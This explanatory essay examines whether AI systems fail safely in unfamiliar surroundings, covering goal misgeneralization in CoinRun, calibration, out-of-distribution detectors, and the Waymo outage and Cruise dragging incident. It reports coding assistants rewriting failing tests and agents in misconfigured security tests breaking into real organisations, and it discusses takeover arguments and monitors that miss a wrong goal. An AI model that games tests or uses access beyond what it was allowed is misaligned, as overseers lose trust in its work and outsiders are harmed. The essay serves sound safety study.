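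The delivery robot used its skill at weaving between pedestrians every day in the first city, and that skill will still work in the second city if pedestrians there move in much the same way. But the skill doesn't ensure that the robot is heading for the right door. Christiano's claim is about where competence comes from, while the conjecture adds that competence and the right aim fail at the same point. The argument for reassurance depends on that addition, which Christiano rejected.

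### An agent that runs past the coin

The standard counterexample comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and is rewarded for success. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and by the end, according to Plaut, the agent collected it about 95% of the time.

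The experimenters then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the far wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. It had learned to go right, which earned the same reward as going for the coin as long as the coin was on the right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system in new surroundings competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. A second agent, which had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

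Langosco and colleagues compare this with what happens when they alter the contrast of the picture that the agent receives. The character then dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the wall, which is a failure of capability. So the same agent in the same game can fail in the harmless way that the premise predicts or in the way that it rules out, depending on what has changed. Moving the coin, which a person would hardly consider a change, leaves the agent's skills intact, but altering the contrast interferes with them.

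"Ignores the coin" is a slight exaggeration. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that proposes a remedy, reports that a standard agent still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent did so in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Presumably both agents often pick up the coin because it is on their way. A tester who looked only at the success rate would see it drop from about 95% to about 59% and might conclude that the agent had become clumsy.

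To tell the two kinds of failure apart, researchers have to score the agent on the goal it may have learned by mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for several small games. The researchers first checked that their policies performed well in levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute called for the same behaviour, then looked at levels where they called for different behaviour. In one game, a mouse collects keys and opens chests. No level of the second kind had more than three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake. The results suggested that the policies were still skilled enough to pursue the substitute goal, even though the researchers had never rewarded it.

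### Why the aim can fail first

Plaut's coffee robot is in the same position as the CoinRun agent, since its training does not settle what to do about a vase. It may still make excellent coffee, and a robot with a strong and accurate arm will efficiently clear the vase off the counter if it is in the way.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, defines this problem formally. Let U be the intended goal and V some other goal. Training is ambiguous between them if an agent pursuing U and an agent pursuing V would behave identically in every training situation. The agent misgeneralizes if, in new situations, it is robustly capable by the standard of V but its policies are very poor by the standard of U. The paper proves that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially different V, it may produce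 an agent that pursues V in new situations.

The proof shows only that this may happen. How often it happens depends on which of the two goals the training method tends to find first. In CoinRun, "go right" is a very simple rule, and the agent learned it. If the intended goal is the simpler one, the ambiguity may do no harm.

More varied training also helps. Rohin Shah, one of the optimists about fixing problems as they come up, repeated the CoinRun experiment with colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to go for coins anywhere in the level. This supports the optimists, because a fairly small amount of variety removed the ambiguity across the whole level. But the experimenters already knew that the coin's position was the problem, while the makers of the coffee robot would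 have had to anticipate the problem with vases.

If engineers could predict which aim a given course of training will produce, they would not have to anticipate every situation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for predicting agents' behaviour from their training pipeline. The study covers agents from more than 100 pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and the predictions fit the results well. Nobody has yet shown that such predictions work for a car or a household robot.

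Some alignment researchers also argue more generally that skills should survive a move better than aims do, because feedback from the world corrects a lack of skill. If a robot misjudges how slippery the pavement is, its wheels spin, and a robot that can learn from this will adjust. If it heads for the wrong door, its wheels grip and it arrives on time. Nothing in the street shows that the aim was wrong, because only the people who set the aim know that. The argument applies best to systems that notice their own errors and try again. Many deployed policies are fixed once they leave the factory, so an unfamiliar surface can make them fail as thoroughly as an unfamiliar aim can.

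### Are these only toys?

One objection is that video game characters tell us little about serious machines. The CoinRun agent trained on a narrow set of levels, so it is not very surprising that it found a shortcut. A system with broader training might not make such a crude mistake, just as the tidying robots that had trained in about a hundred homes coped with new ones. In the studies from 2025 and 2026, the effect appeared in more games and under many kinds of training, which partly answers the objection, but most of those studies still used game-like environments.

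The evidence from larger models is less direct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with a newer finding about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. When researchers further trained such a model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice or answers that get a high score by cheating, it became misaligned much more broadly, including on subjects the examples had not covered. The paper also cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

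These results count against the idea that aims and abilities always fail together, since a model can start giving bad advice while keeping its command of language. But the researchers changed the models' training, whereas moving the robot to a second city changes only its surroundings. The closest equivalent would be a company that retrains its robot for the second city and finds that it now behaves differently in the first. The results therefore make it more plausible that a large system could keep its skills and lose its aim after a move, but they don't show how often that happens.

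More direct evidence came in 2026, when AI developers disclosed that agents in misconfigured security tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. The agents were operating outside the closed exercise the testers had intended, but they were still competent at hacking.

Another reply to the toy objection is that people already see misdirected competence and mistake it for clumsiness. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay for general readers, imagines a military drone that shoots a child wearing a hat. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore one and every civilian was bareheaded. A drone that cannot aim hits people only by accident, but one that has learned to target hats will keep hitting people who wear them, and better aim would make it more dangerous. The essay also gives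 everyday examples, such as coding assistants that rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program. They are able to leave the test alone, but their training rewarded them for tests that pass.

One can object that on this view every software bug counts as misalignment. The hat-shooting drone could equally be described as lacking the skill to recognise soldiers. The driving model that changed lanes for traffic cones, and failed when only the warning sign was left, is just as hard to classify. It is probably best to ask whether the system, in its new surroundings, still does well by some standard other than the intended one, rather than argue about the label. The CoinRun agent reaches the wall, and the drone hits the hats. Such a system will fail in the same direction every time, which makes it more dangerous than one that fails at random.

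### Would advanced systems be too buggy to succeed?

Some people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity make a broader argument from incompetence. They accept that nobody will give an advanced system perfectly good aims, but say that nobody will give it perfect reasoning either. A system needs much more ability to succeed at something disastrous than to attempt it. They therefore expect many systems to try and fail before any can succeed, and expect those failures to serve as warnings.

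The gap between the two levels is supposed to come from how developers find faults. They test a system on the work it is meant to do, so they wouldn't test a factory-management program on world politics. A plan to seize power would include many steps for which no training data exist, such as running a secret organisation in dozens of countries, and the system would have to get them right the first time. On this view, such a plan is more like driving than like the board game Go. A Go program can improve by playing millions of games against itself, but driverless cars have taken far longer than people expected because unusual events keep happening on the streets.

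Critics have several answers. Developers correct software quickly, so the first version good enough to be useful may also be good enough to be dangerous. Go programs went from beating some good players to beating all of them within months, which suggests that a stage of partial competence may be short. People who are generally intelligent teach themselves what they need in a new field, and a generally intelligent system might do the same. A patient system that knew its own weaknesses could put off the steps it was bad at. And if one company deliberately builds a system with gaps in its abilities, another may build one without those gaps because it would be more useful.

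The dispute about the far future depends mainly on how wide the gap is and how long it lasts, and no experiment has measured either. For driverless cars and delivery robots, though, the sceptics' argument gives reason to worry. It assumes that fixing faults in one area does nothing for the others. To hurt somebody, a car needs to accelerate, steer and keep up speed, which are the skills its makers have tested most. Its response to something strange in the road is more likely to be untested. If the sceptics' reasoning is right, we should expect a car in a new city to drive smoothly but occasionally misjudge what it is driving towards.

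### How much competence harm requires

The premise's second claim, that great harm takes competence, is much more plausible for some kinds of harm than for others. Seizing power over a country takes a long series of correct decisions, which random errors will hardly ever produce. But a vehicle needs only enough mass and speed to kill a pedestrian. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 190,000 joules of kinetic energy, whereas a 50-kilogram pavement robot at 6 km/h has about 70. Even with no policy and just a brick on the accelerator, the car could kill somebody. Control over something large also makes errors dangerous, so the hypothetical agent that overloads a power grid could harm many people through a simple misperception.

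An incompetent system is harmless when it does nothing. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen ways of training a driving policy by reinforcement learning in CARLA, the simulator used for *Fail2Drive*. It tested the policies on ten unfamiliar routes in the town where they had trained. Policies trained with VLM-RM finished none of the routes, covered 3.6 metres on average and hit nothing. Policies trained with ASAP-PPO also finished none, but they kept moving, covered 25 metres on average and had about two collisions in every three runs.

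Huang and colleagues then tested three of the better methods in four simulated towns where the policies had not trained. The methods differ in what they reward. ChatScene-PPO penalises abrupt acceleration and steering. VLM-RL uses a vision-language model to rate whether the scene looks more like a clear road or a crash. DriveVLM-RL, the team's own method, adds a larger model that describes dangers as they develop over consecutive frames, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The larger model is used only during training.

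The first figure in each cell of the table is for the training town, and the second is the average over the four unfamiliar towns.

| Method | Routes completed successfully (%) | Collisions per run | Mean collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40 → 14.3 | 0.60 → 0.33 | 6.05 → 10.84 |
| VLM-RL | 40 → 6.8 | 0.10 → 0.22 | 10.09 → 11.04 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57 → 5.8 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 1.75 → 4.93 |

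All three methods became very bad at their task in the unfamiliar towns. Their mean collision speed also rose, whereas gentler collisions would be expected if a loss of competence made a system less dangerous. Part of the rise may come from the towns, since one has a large highway where all three policies drove faster.

The severity of failures also varied separately from their frequency. In unfamiliar towns, ChatScene-PPO completed the most routes, VLM-RL had the fewest collisions and DriveVLM-RL had the slowest collisions. An engineer who chose by success rate would pick ChatScene-PPO, whose collisions were the most frequent of the three and more than twice as fast as DriveVLM-RL's. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a collision at 11 km/h has about five times the energy of one at 4.93 km/h. DriveVLM-RL's average speed in these towns was only about a tenth lower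 than that of the other two methods, so its policies must often have slowed down before they hit something.

The same pattern appeared when Huang and colleagues retrained the three methods without a penalty for collisions and tested them in the home town. VLM-RL again had the fewest collisions, 0.13 per run compared with 0.20 for DriveVLM-RL, but its collisions happened at 4.59 km/h, compared with 0.69 km/h for DriveVLM-RL.

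These results give the optimists some support. DriveVLM-RL failed on about 94% of its runs in unfamiliar towns, but at least two thirds of those failures involved no collision. Some runs ended because the car had drifted more than three metres from the centre of its lane. Most failures of a confused driver may well be of this kind. They harm nobody on an empty simulated street, but on a real street a car three metres from the centre of its lane can be on the pavement or in oncoming traffic.

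The collision speeds are rough estimates, because each comes from three training runs with few collisions. The spread reported for VLM-RL in one town implies a single crash at about 20 km/h, averaged with two crash-free runs counted as zero. DriveVLM-RL's advantage was also uneven. In one of the four towns, its mean collision speed was 10.97 km/h, about six times the figure in the town where it was trained. All the policies averaged under 21 km/h everywhere, so the experiment included no crashes comparable to those at city speed or to those real robotaxis have had.

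## Does a system know when it is somewhere unfamiliar?

In unfamiliar surroundings, a system can cause harm by skilfully pursuing the wrong aim or simply by driving badly, so safety depends heavily on the third premise, that the system can detect when its surroundings are unfamiliar. To do this, it must compute some number that changes when the surroundings do, early enough to prevent an accident. The obvious candidate is the confidence that most networks already attach to their outputs.

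### Where confidence comes from

Suppose the delivery robot's vision network sorts the pavement ahead into three classes: clear, pedestrian or cyclist. It first gives each class a score, which can be any number. The softmax formula then turns the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)].

With scores of 2 for clear, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The network's answer is "clear", with a confidence of 66.5%.

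The percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 therefore give the same percentages as scores of 3, 2 and 1, even though the lower scores might mean that the picture fits none of the classes. The percentages must also add up to 100, so if a horse is standing on the pavement, the network still has to divide the 100% among "clear", "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Testers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group the network's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. For example, if 700 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 95% and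 90% of them are right, while the other 300 have an average confidence of 60% and half of them are right, the error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065.

A network can have a low calibration error and still give no useful warning of its mistakes. If it is right 80% of the time and its confidence is always 80%, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. To be useful as a warning, confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

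### Confidence that grows with distance

A common type of network can become more certain as its input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

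If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to the distance. If the robot's scores went from 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0, its confidence in "clear" would rise from 66.5% to 95.0%, and further growth would bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens in almost every direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives a related proof that simple ReLU networks, once trained, become linear along any direction from the origin.

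*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot grow without limit on real images, because no pixel can be brighter than white. Confidence can still grow a great deal. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained to read handwritten digits, the median factor was only 1.5. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 98.7% of the images.

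In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested changes that robots are more likely to meet than amplified noise. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, including blur, to standard collections of photographs at five strengths each. Stronger distortion made both accuracy and calibration worse. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network had a calibration error of 0.057 or less in the best quarter of the 80 distorted sets and 0.288 or more in the worst quarter.

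The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing 6, 3 and 0 by three, for example, lowers the robot's 95.0% to 66.5%. Engineers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out data from the original surroundings. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, this lowered the figure for the worst quarter only from 0.288 to 0.180, because a constant that suits the original surroundings can be too small for others. Averaging the outputs of ten copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point, lowered it to 0.110. Five copies gave most of the benefit, while making a single network larger gave none at medium or high levels of distortion.

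Their test on bacterial DNA was harder. The networks had learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria, and the researchers mixed in samples from 60 classes that were not in the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Newer vision, robot and language models

Newer image networks are often underconfident on images like those they were trained on. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer networks were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older, less accurate network.

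On a fresh collection of photographs gathered in the same way as the original, the newer networks' calibration error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older networks' error rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. The improvement was partly luck, because shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks, though less in the newer ones. The newer networks had been underconfident, so this moved them towards the right level, while the older ones were already overconfident and became more so.

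An engineer who corrects a network's excess caution on familiar photographs may therefore remove a safety margin it needs on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method, cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another newer network, every recalibration method that Hekler and colleagues tried made calibration worse at the two strongest levels of distortion. Every method also made it worse on the fresh photographs, even though few people could tell these from the originals.

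The older pattern returned when the researchers trained the networks further on pictures from a collection of about 10,000 skin lesion images. Calibration again got worse as distortion got stronger, whatever the network's design. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the networks did well on ordinary photographs because they had been trained on vast numbers of similar ones. A robot maker with a few months of street recordings may have too little data to get such good results.

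*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studied four robot-control models on LIBERO's simulated household tasks. Models of this type pick each movement from a list of options, and the researchers took the average probability of the chosen options as the robot's confidence. This confidence matched the actual success rate best about halfway through a task. Towards the end it often became misleading again, because it measures certainty about the next movement rather than about the whole task. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may be quite certain how to move its arm next, although the task can no longer succeed.

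In one simulated trial with a wine bottle, confidence fell sharply before the arm touched the bottle, so a monitor could have stopped the robot in time. In another trial, the same monitor would have interrupted a robot that went on to succeed. Confidence also depended on how the experimenters phrased the instruction, and averaging it over 20 rewordings cut the calibration error by up to about 40%. All of these results come from tasks for which the models had received special training, where one would expect confidence to be most reliable.

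Language models can state their confidence in words. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. It scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two models beat the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random with calibrated confidence.

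The errors can be much larger on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a leading model 87 open problems in mathematics and asked for its chance of solving each. The model's average answer was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. The average squared gap between its stated chance and the outcome was 0.351, whereas answering "10%" every time would have scored about 0.09. The model still tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.714), although nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. If this ranking is sound, engineers can correct the inflated percentages once they have results from the new kind of problem, but the delivery robot's makers have no such results until it has worked in the second city.

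Some researchers are more hopeful. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the models' internal activity contains a better estimate of their accuracy than the one they state, and presents a method that reads this estimate and adjusts the stated confidence to match. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a language model trained with a new method was well calibrated on other sets of questions. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training models to state their confidence on mathematics problems also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, but it still describes calibration outside the training data as challenging. A robot steered by a language model might benefit from such methods, though none of these tests involved a camera on a street.

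### A drift towards a constant answer

There is also good evidence that networks give more cautious outputs when their inputs are unfamiliar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs often drift towards a constant answer, which is roughly the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a probability close to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, a network that has drifted all the way gives each class 10%, so its low confidence would be easy to notice.

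Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signal it receives by a set of weights and adds constants called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar image produces patterns that match the weights less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. By the last layers, most of the output comes from the biases, which don't depend on the image. Kang and colleagues measured this weakening in several networks. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced something close to the best single answer to give for every image. They also proved that the signal can easily collapse in this way in a simplified type of network.

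The drift appeared across eight datasets, with three ways of measuring error in training, and in networks for images and text. Some of the shifts between training and test data were artificial, such as added blur. The natural ones went from photographs to sketches, from product pictures of furniture to clip art, and from skin images of patients in one country to those of patients in another. To measure the size of each shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the old. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant answer.

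The evidence from text is weaker. The shift was from one group of Amazon reviewers to another, and the researchers made it larger by keeping only the reviews that the network had misclassified. A network probably tends to be less certain about such reviews even when the reviewers are familiar.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool a network, produced a stronger internal signal than ordinary images and pushed the outputs away from the constant answer. Another exception occurred without an attacker, in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Its estimates drifted towards the constant answer when the pictures were blurred, as expected, but rose away from it when the researchers added speckled noise. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, so the noise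 strengthened a cue it relied on even though it made the pictures less like the training data overall.

Kang and colleagues' results are compatible with Hein and colleagues' proof, which is about inputs that move without limit in one direction, while Kang and colleagues tested pictures that people might actually take. Hein and colleagues' experiments also found lower average confidence on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones. For a robot in a new city, the drift that Kang and colleagues measured is therefore the better guide to what happens when its images look very strange.

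Whether the drift makes the robot safer depends on the constant answer. If 98% of the robot's training images show a clear pavement, the best constant answer is "clear", with 98% confidence. A network that has lost all information about the street would then send the robot forward.

Engineers can choose what a network predicts so that, if it drifts to a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, that answer is safe. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for a right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so a network that has drifted to predicting these average rewards declines. As they distorted the images more, this network declined more often, while a standard classifier almost never did. The two scored about equally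 on familiar images, so testing on those alone would not have shown which was safer.

### When the unfamiliar looks familiar

The drift grows with the size of the shift, so it should be weakest for the slight changes that concern us here. The mechanism also suggests this, because an image that resembles the training data sends a strong signal through the network even if the right response has changed.

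Hein and colleagues' results for the network that reads digits fit this prediction. Its average confidence was 99% on digits, 49% on grey photographs of animals and vehicles, 65% on pictures of clothing and 82% on handwritten letters. The network can only answer with a digit, so nearly all its answers to the unfamiliar pictures were wrong, and it was most confident about the ones that looked most like digits. (A few letters, such as O, would fool a person too.)

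When the change in appearance is a good guide to how much the right response changes, optimists can fairly reply that a slight shift usually causes few extra errors, so the system has less need of a warning. That reply doesn't apply to a construction site where only the traffic cones are missing, or to the empty street where traffic keeps to the other side. If the street looks exactly as it would where the network was trained, the network will be just as confident, and no detector that uses only the picture can tell the difference. Kang and colleagues study only covariate shift, which excludes such cases.

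### What detectors catch and what they miss

An OOD detector computes how unusual an input is and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The simplest kind raises an alarm when the network's confidence is low. Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. To reduce that number, they also tried training the network on noise images and penalising any confidence about them. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly let through.

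| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training (%) | With noise training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 12.1 | 0.3 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 78.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Classrooms | 66.7 | 67.7 |

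The remedy worked very well on images that looked quite different from the training data but barely helped on similar ones. These networks are small by today's standards, and newer detectors may well have lower error rates. But any method that learns to flag noise as unfamiliar has the same difficulty with a new city, because a new city looks nothing like noise.

Another detector runs several copies of the network and raises an alarm when they disagree. It makes use of underspecification, because when the copies have learned different rules, their disagreement provides a warning that no single copy could. But copies trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If every construction site in the data had cones, all the copies may have learned to look for cones, and they will agree at a site without them. Running ten copies also takes ten times as much computing as running one, which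 matters for a small battery-powered robot.

A detector can also measure how far a new image is from the training images, usually by comparing the features that the network has extracted from them. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, where the influence of each training example fades with distance, the probabilities become almost equal far from the training data, so the network is no longer confident there. However, the measured distance can mislead because it depends on the features. A vision network that misses people under umbrellas may give them much the same features as an empty pavement, and the distance will then be small.

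An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. It does this well for the sort of input it trained on and usually badly for anything else, so a large reconstruction error is a sign of unfamiliar surroundings. A participant in the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* gives the example of a factory robot that drops a part and opens the emergency exit while trying to retrieve it. Daylight, sky and distant buildings are nothing like the inside of the factory, so the autoencoder rebuilds them badly and a simpler controller stops the robot.

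Another participant replies with a harder case, in which somebody installs a new machine with some AI of its own in the factory. The robot has never worked beside such a machine, so its training may not have taught it the right behaviour. But the machine looks and moves much like the others, so the autoencoder reconstructs the picture well and raises no alarm. Even if the training data cover everything the autoencoder can represent, it may represent the new machine as something else. A driverless car in a new city will mostly have this problem, since streets, cars and pedestrians look much the same everywhere.

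The first participant then suggests a further check, in which the robot predicts what its sensors will show over the next few moments, compares the prediction with the actual readings, and shuts down if the total error is larger than usual. This might catch the new machine if it moves unexpectedly, though perhaps only once it is already moving towards the robot. The check would be much less useful against a wrong goal. An agent that runs past the coin can still predict the next few frames accurately, because the world is behaving as it did in training.

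All of these detectors judge one input at a time, so they can miss a shift that shows only in the proportions, such as a street with ten times the usual number of cyclists. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) studied tests that compare a batch of new inputs with a batch from the training data. The most effective test overall ran both batches through a trained classifier and checked whether the distribution of its outputs differed between them. The makers could use such a test to learn within a few days that the second city has more cyclists, but the robot could not use it to judge whether the object in front of it is unfamiliar. These tests also compress the images before comparing them, which can hide a shift, though Rabanser and colleagues think this is unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately.

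Many detected shifts are harmless in practice. To check whether one is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the new inputs that look least like the old ones, then seeing whether the system gets them right. This is a sensible way to learn about a new city, but the labels take time to collect.

### Rare shifts and false alarms

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose the robot has 10,000 encounters a day in its home city and ten of them are unfamiliar. If its detector is as good as the one that separated digits from letters, it passes 95% of familiar inputs and catches 62.6% of unfamiliar ones. It will raise about 500 false alarms a day and about six real ones, so about one alarm in 80 will be real. It will also miss about four of the ten unfamiliar encounters.

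The proportion of useful alarms is lower still, because the robot handles many unfamiliar things well. The driving models in *Fail2Drive*, for example, mostly kept driving correctly past an unusual crowd on the pavement. If only one in five unfamiliar encounters would confuse the robot, about one alarm in 400 prevents a mistake.

The makers could cut false alarms to about ten a day by setting the detector to let 99.9% of familiar encounters pass, but it would then miss more of the unfamiliar ones. Tests on whole batches have the same problem on a smaller scale. Rabanser and colleagues used the common 5% significance level, which allows a false alarm in one test out of 20. A company that ran such a test every day in a city where nothing had changed could expect about 18 false alarms a year.

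A larger share of the alarms will be real just after a move, when more encounters are unfamiliar. If one encounter in ten is unfamiliar in the second city, the same detector will raise about 626 real alarms and 450 false ones a day. But it will still miss about 374 unfamiliar encounters a day, and the robot will have to stop or call for help more than a thousand times.

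## Is stopping or asking for help a safe response?

The delivery robot's thousand or more stops and calls for help a day would be only a nuisance if every stop were harmless and somebody always answered promptly. The fourth premise of the argument for reassurance depends on both conditions.

### From trigger to standstill

Conditions can leave a vehicle's operational design domain while it is on the road, for example when fog comes down or a sensor fails. The vehicle then needs a fallback, which is what it does when its software estimates that it cannot continue safely. It may stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb, or send a question to a remote operator who can see its camera images. Engineers call the end state a minimal risk condition, which usually means the vehicle is stopped out of the way. This carries less risk than the alternatives, but a car stopped on a hard shoulder can still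 be hit.

When a traffic light has lost power, an approaching robotaxi detects that no lamp is lit. Its standing rule is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars can do this unaided, but sometimes they first ask a person to confirm the choice. The car then waits for an answer, and the passenger loses a few seconds if it comes quickly.

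### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that robotaxis stopped mid-ride in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they also sent so many requests for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

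Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening.

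Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut, but admits that its slow responses added to the congestion. Its account omits how many cars stalled and how long they waited, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

A rise in requests for help can stop most of a fleet. In an example with invented figures, 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours of driving, and the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. The cars send fewer than seven a minute, so nobody waits long. Then a power cut makes each car ask once every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet at first sends 40 requests a minute, and the queue grows until 600 cars are standing still and the 200 still moving send only ten requests a minute. Each car then waits an hour for every 20 minutes it drives.

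Dark signals were familiar to these cars, and a test at one junction would probably have gone well. But many more signals than usual went dark that afternoon, which affected every car in the area. A remote centre can serve many cars cheaply as long as their problems are independent, and a shift in surroundings removes that independence. A robotaxi company's first week in a new city could have a similar effect if every car there meets the same unfamiliar kind of junction.

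Waymo introduced the confirmation step as a safety measure when its service was young, and says it worked well in smaller power cuts. The company's remedy is to send cars information about regional outages so that they cross more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a vehicle with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi should have stayed where it was, but it moved. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause.

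According to the summary of Exponent's findings in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the robotaxi correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle up to the first impact. The report said the robotaxi could not have predicted the crash. The robotaxi slowed only slightly before hitting her.

The robotaxi then stopped, but its software had classified the crash as a side impact, so it began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024). It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres) and severely injured her, but she survived. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found contributed to the car's decision to move again. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

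After an ordinary side impact, pulling over is sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. The choice between pulling over and staying put depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit and where, and it got both wrong. The safeguard failed because of the same error that made it necessary. The delivery robot's check for unfamiliar surroundings has the same weakness if it uses the vision model that misses people under umbrellas.

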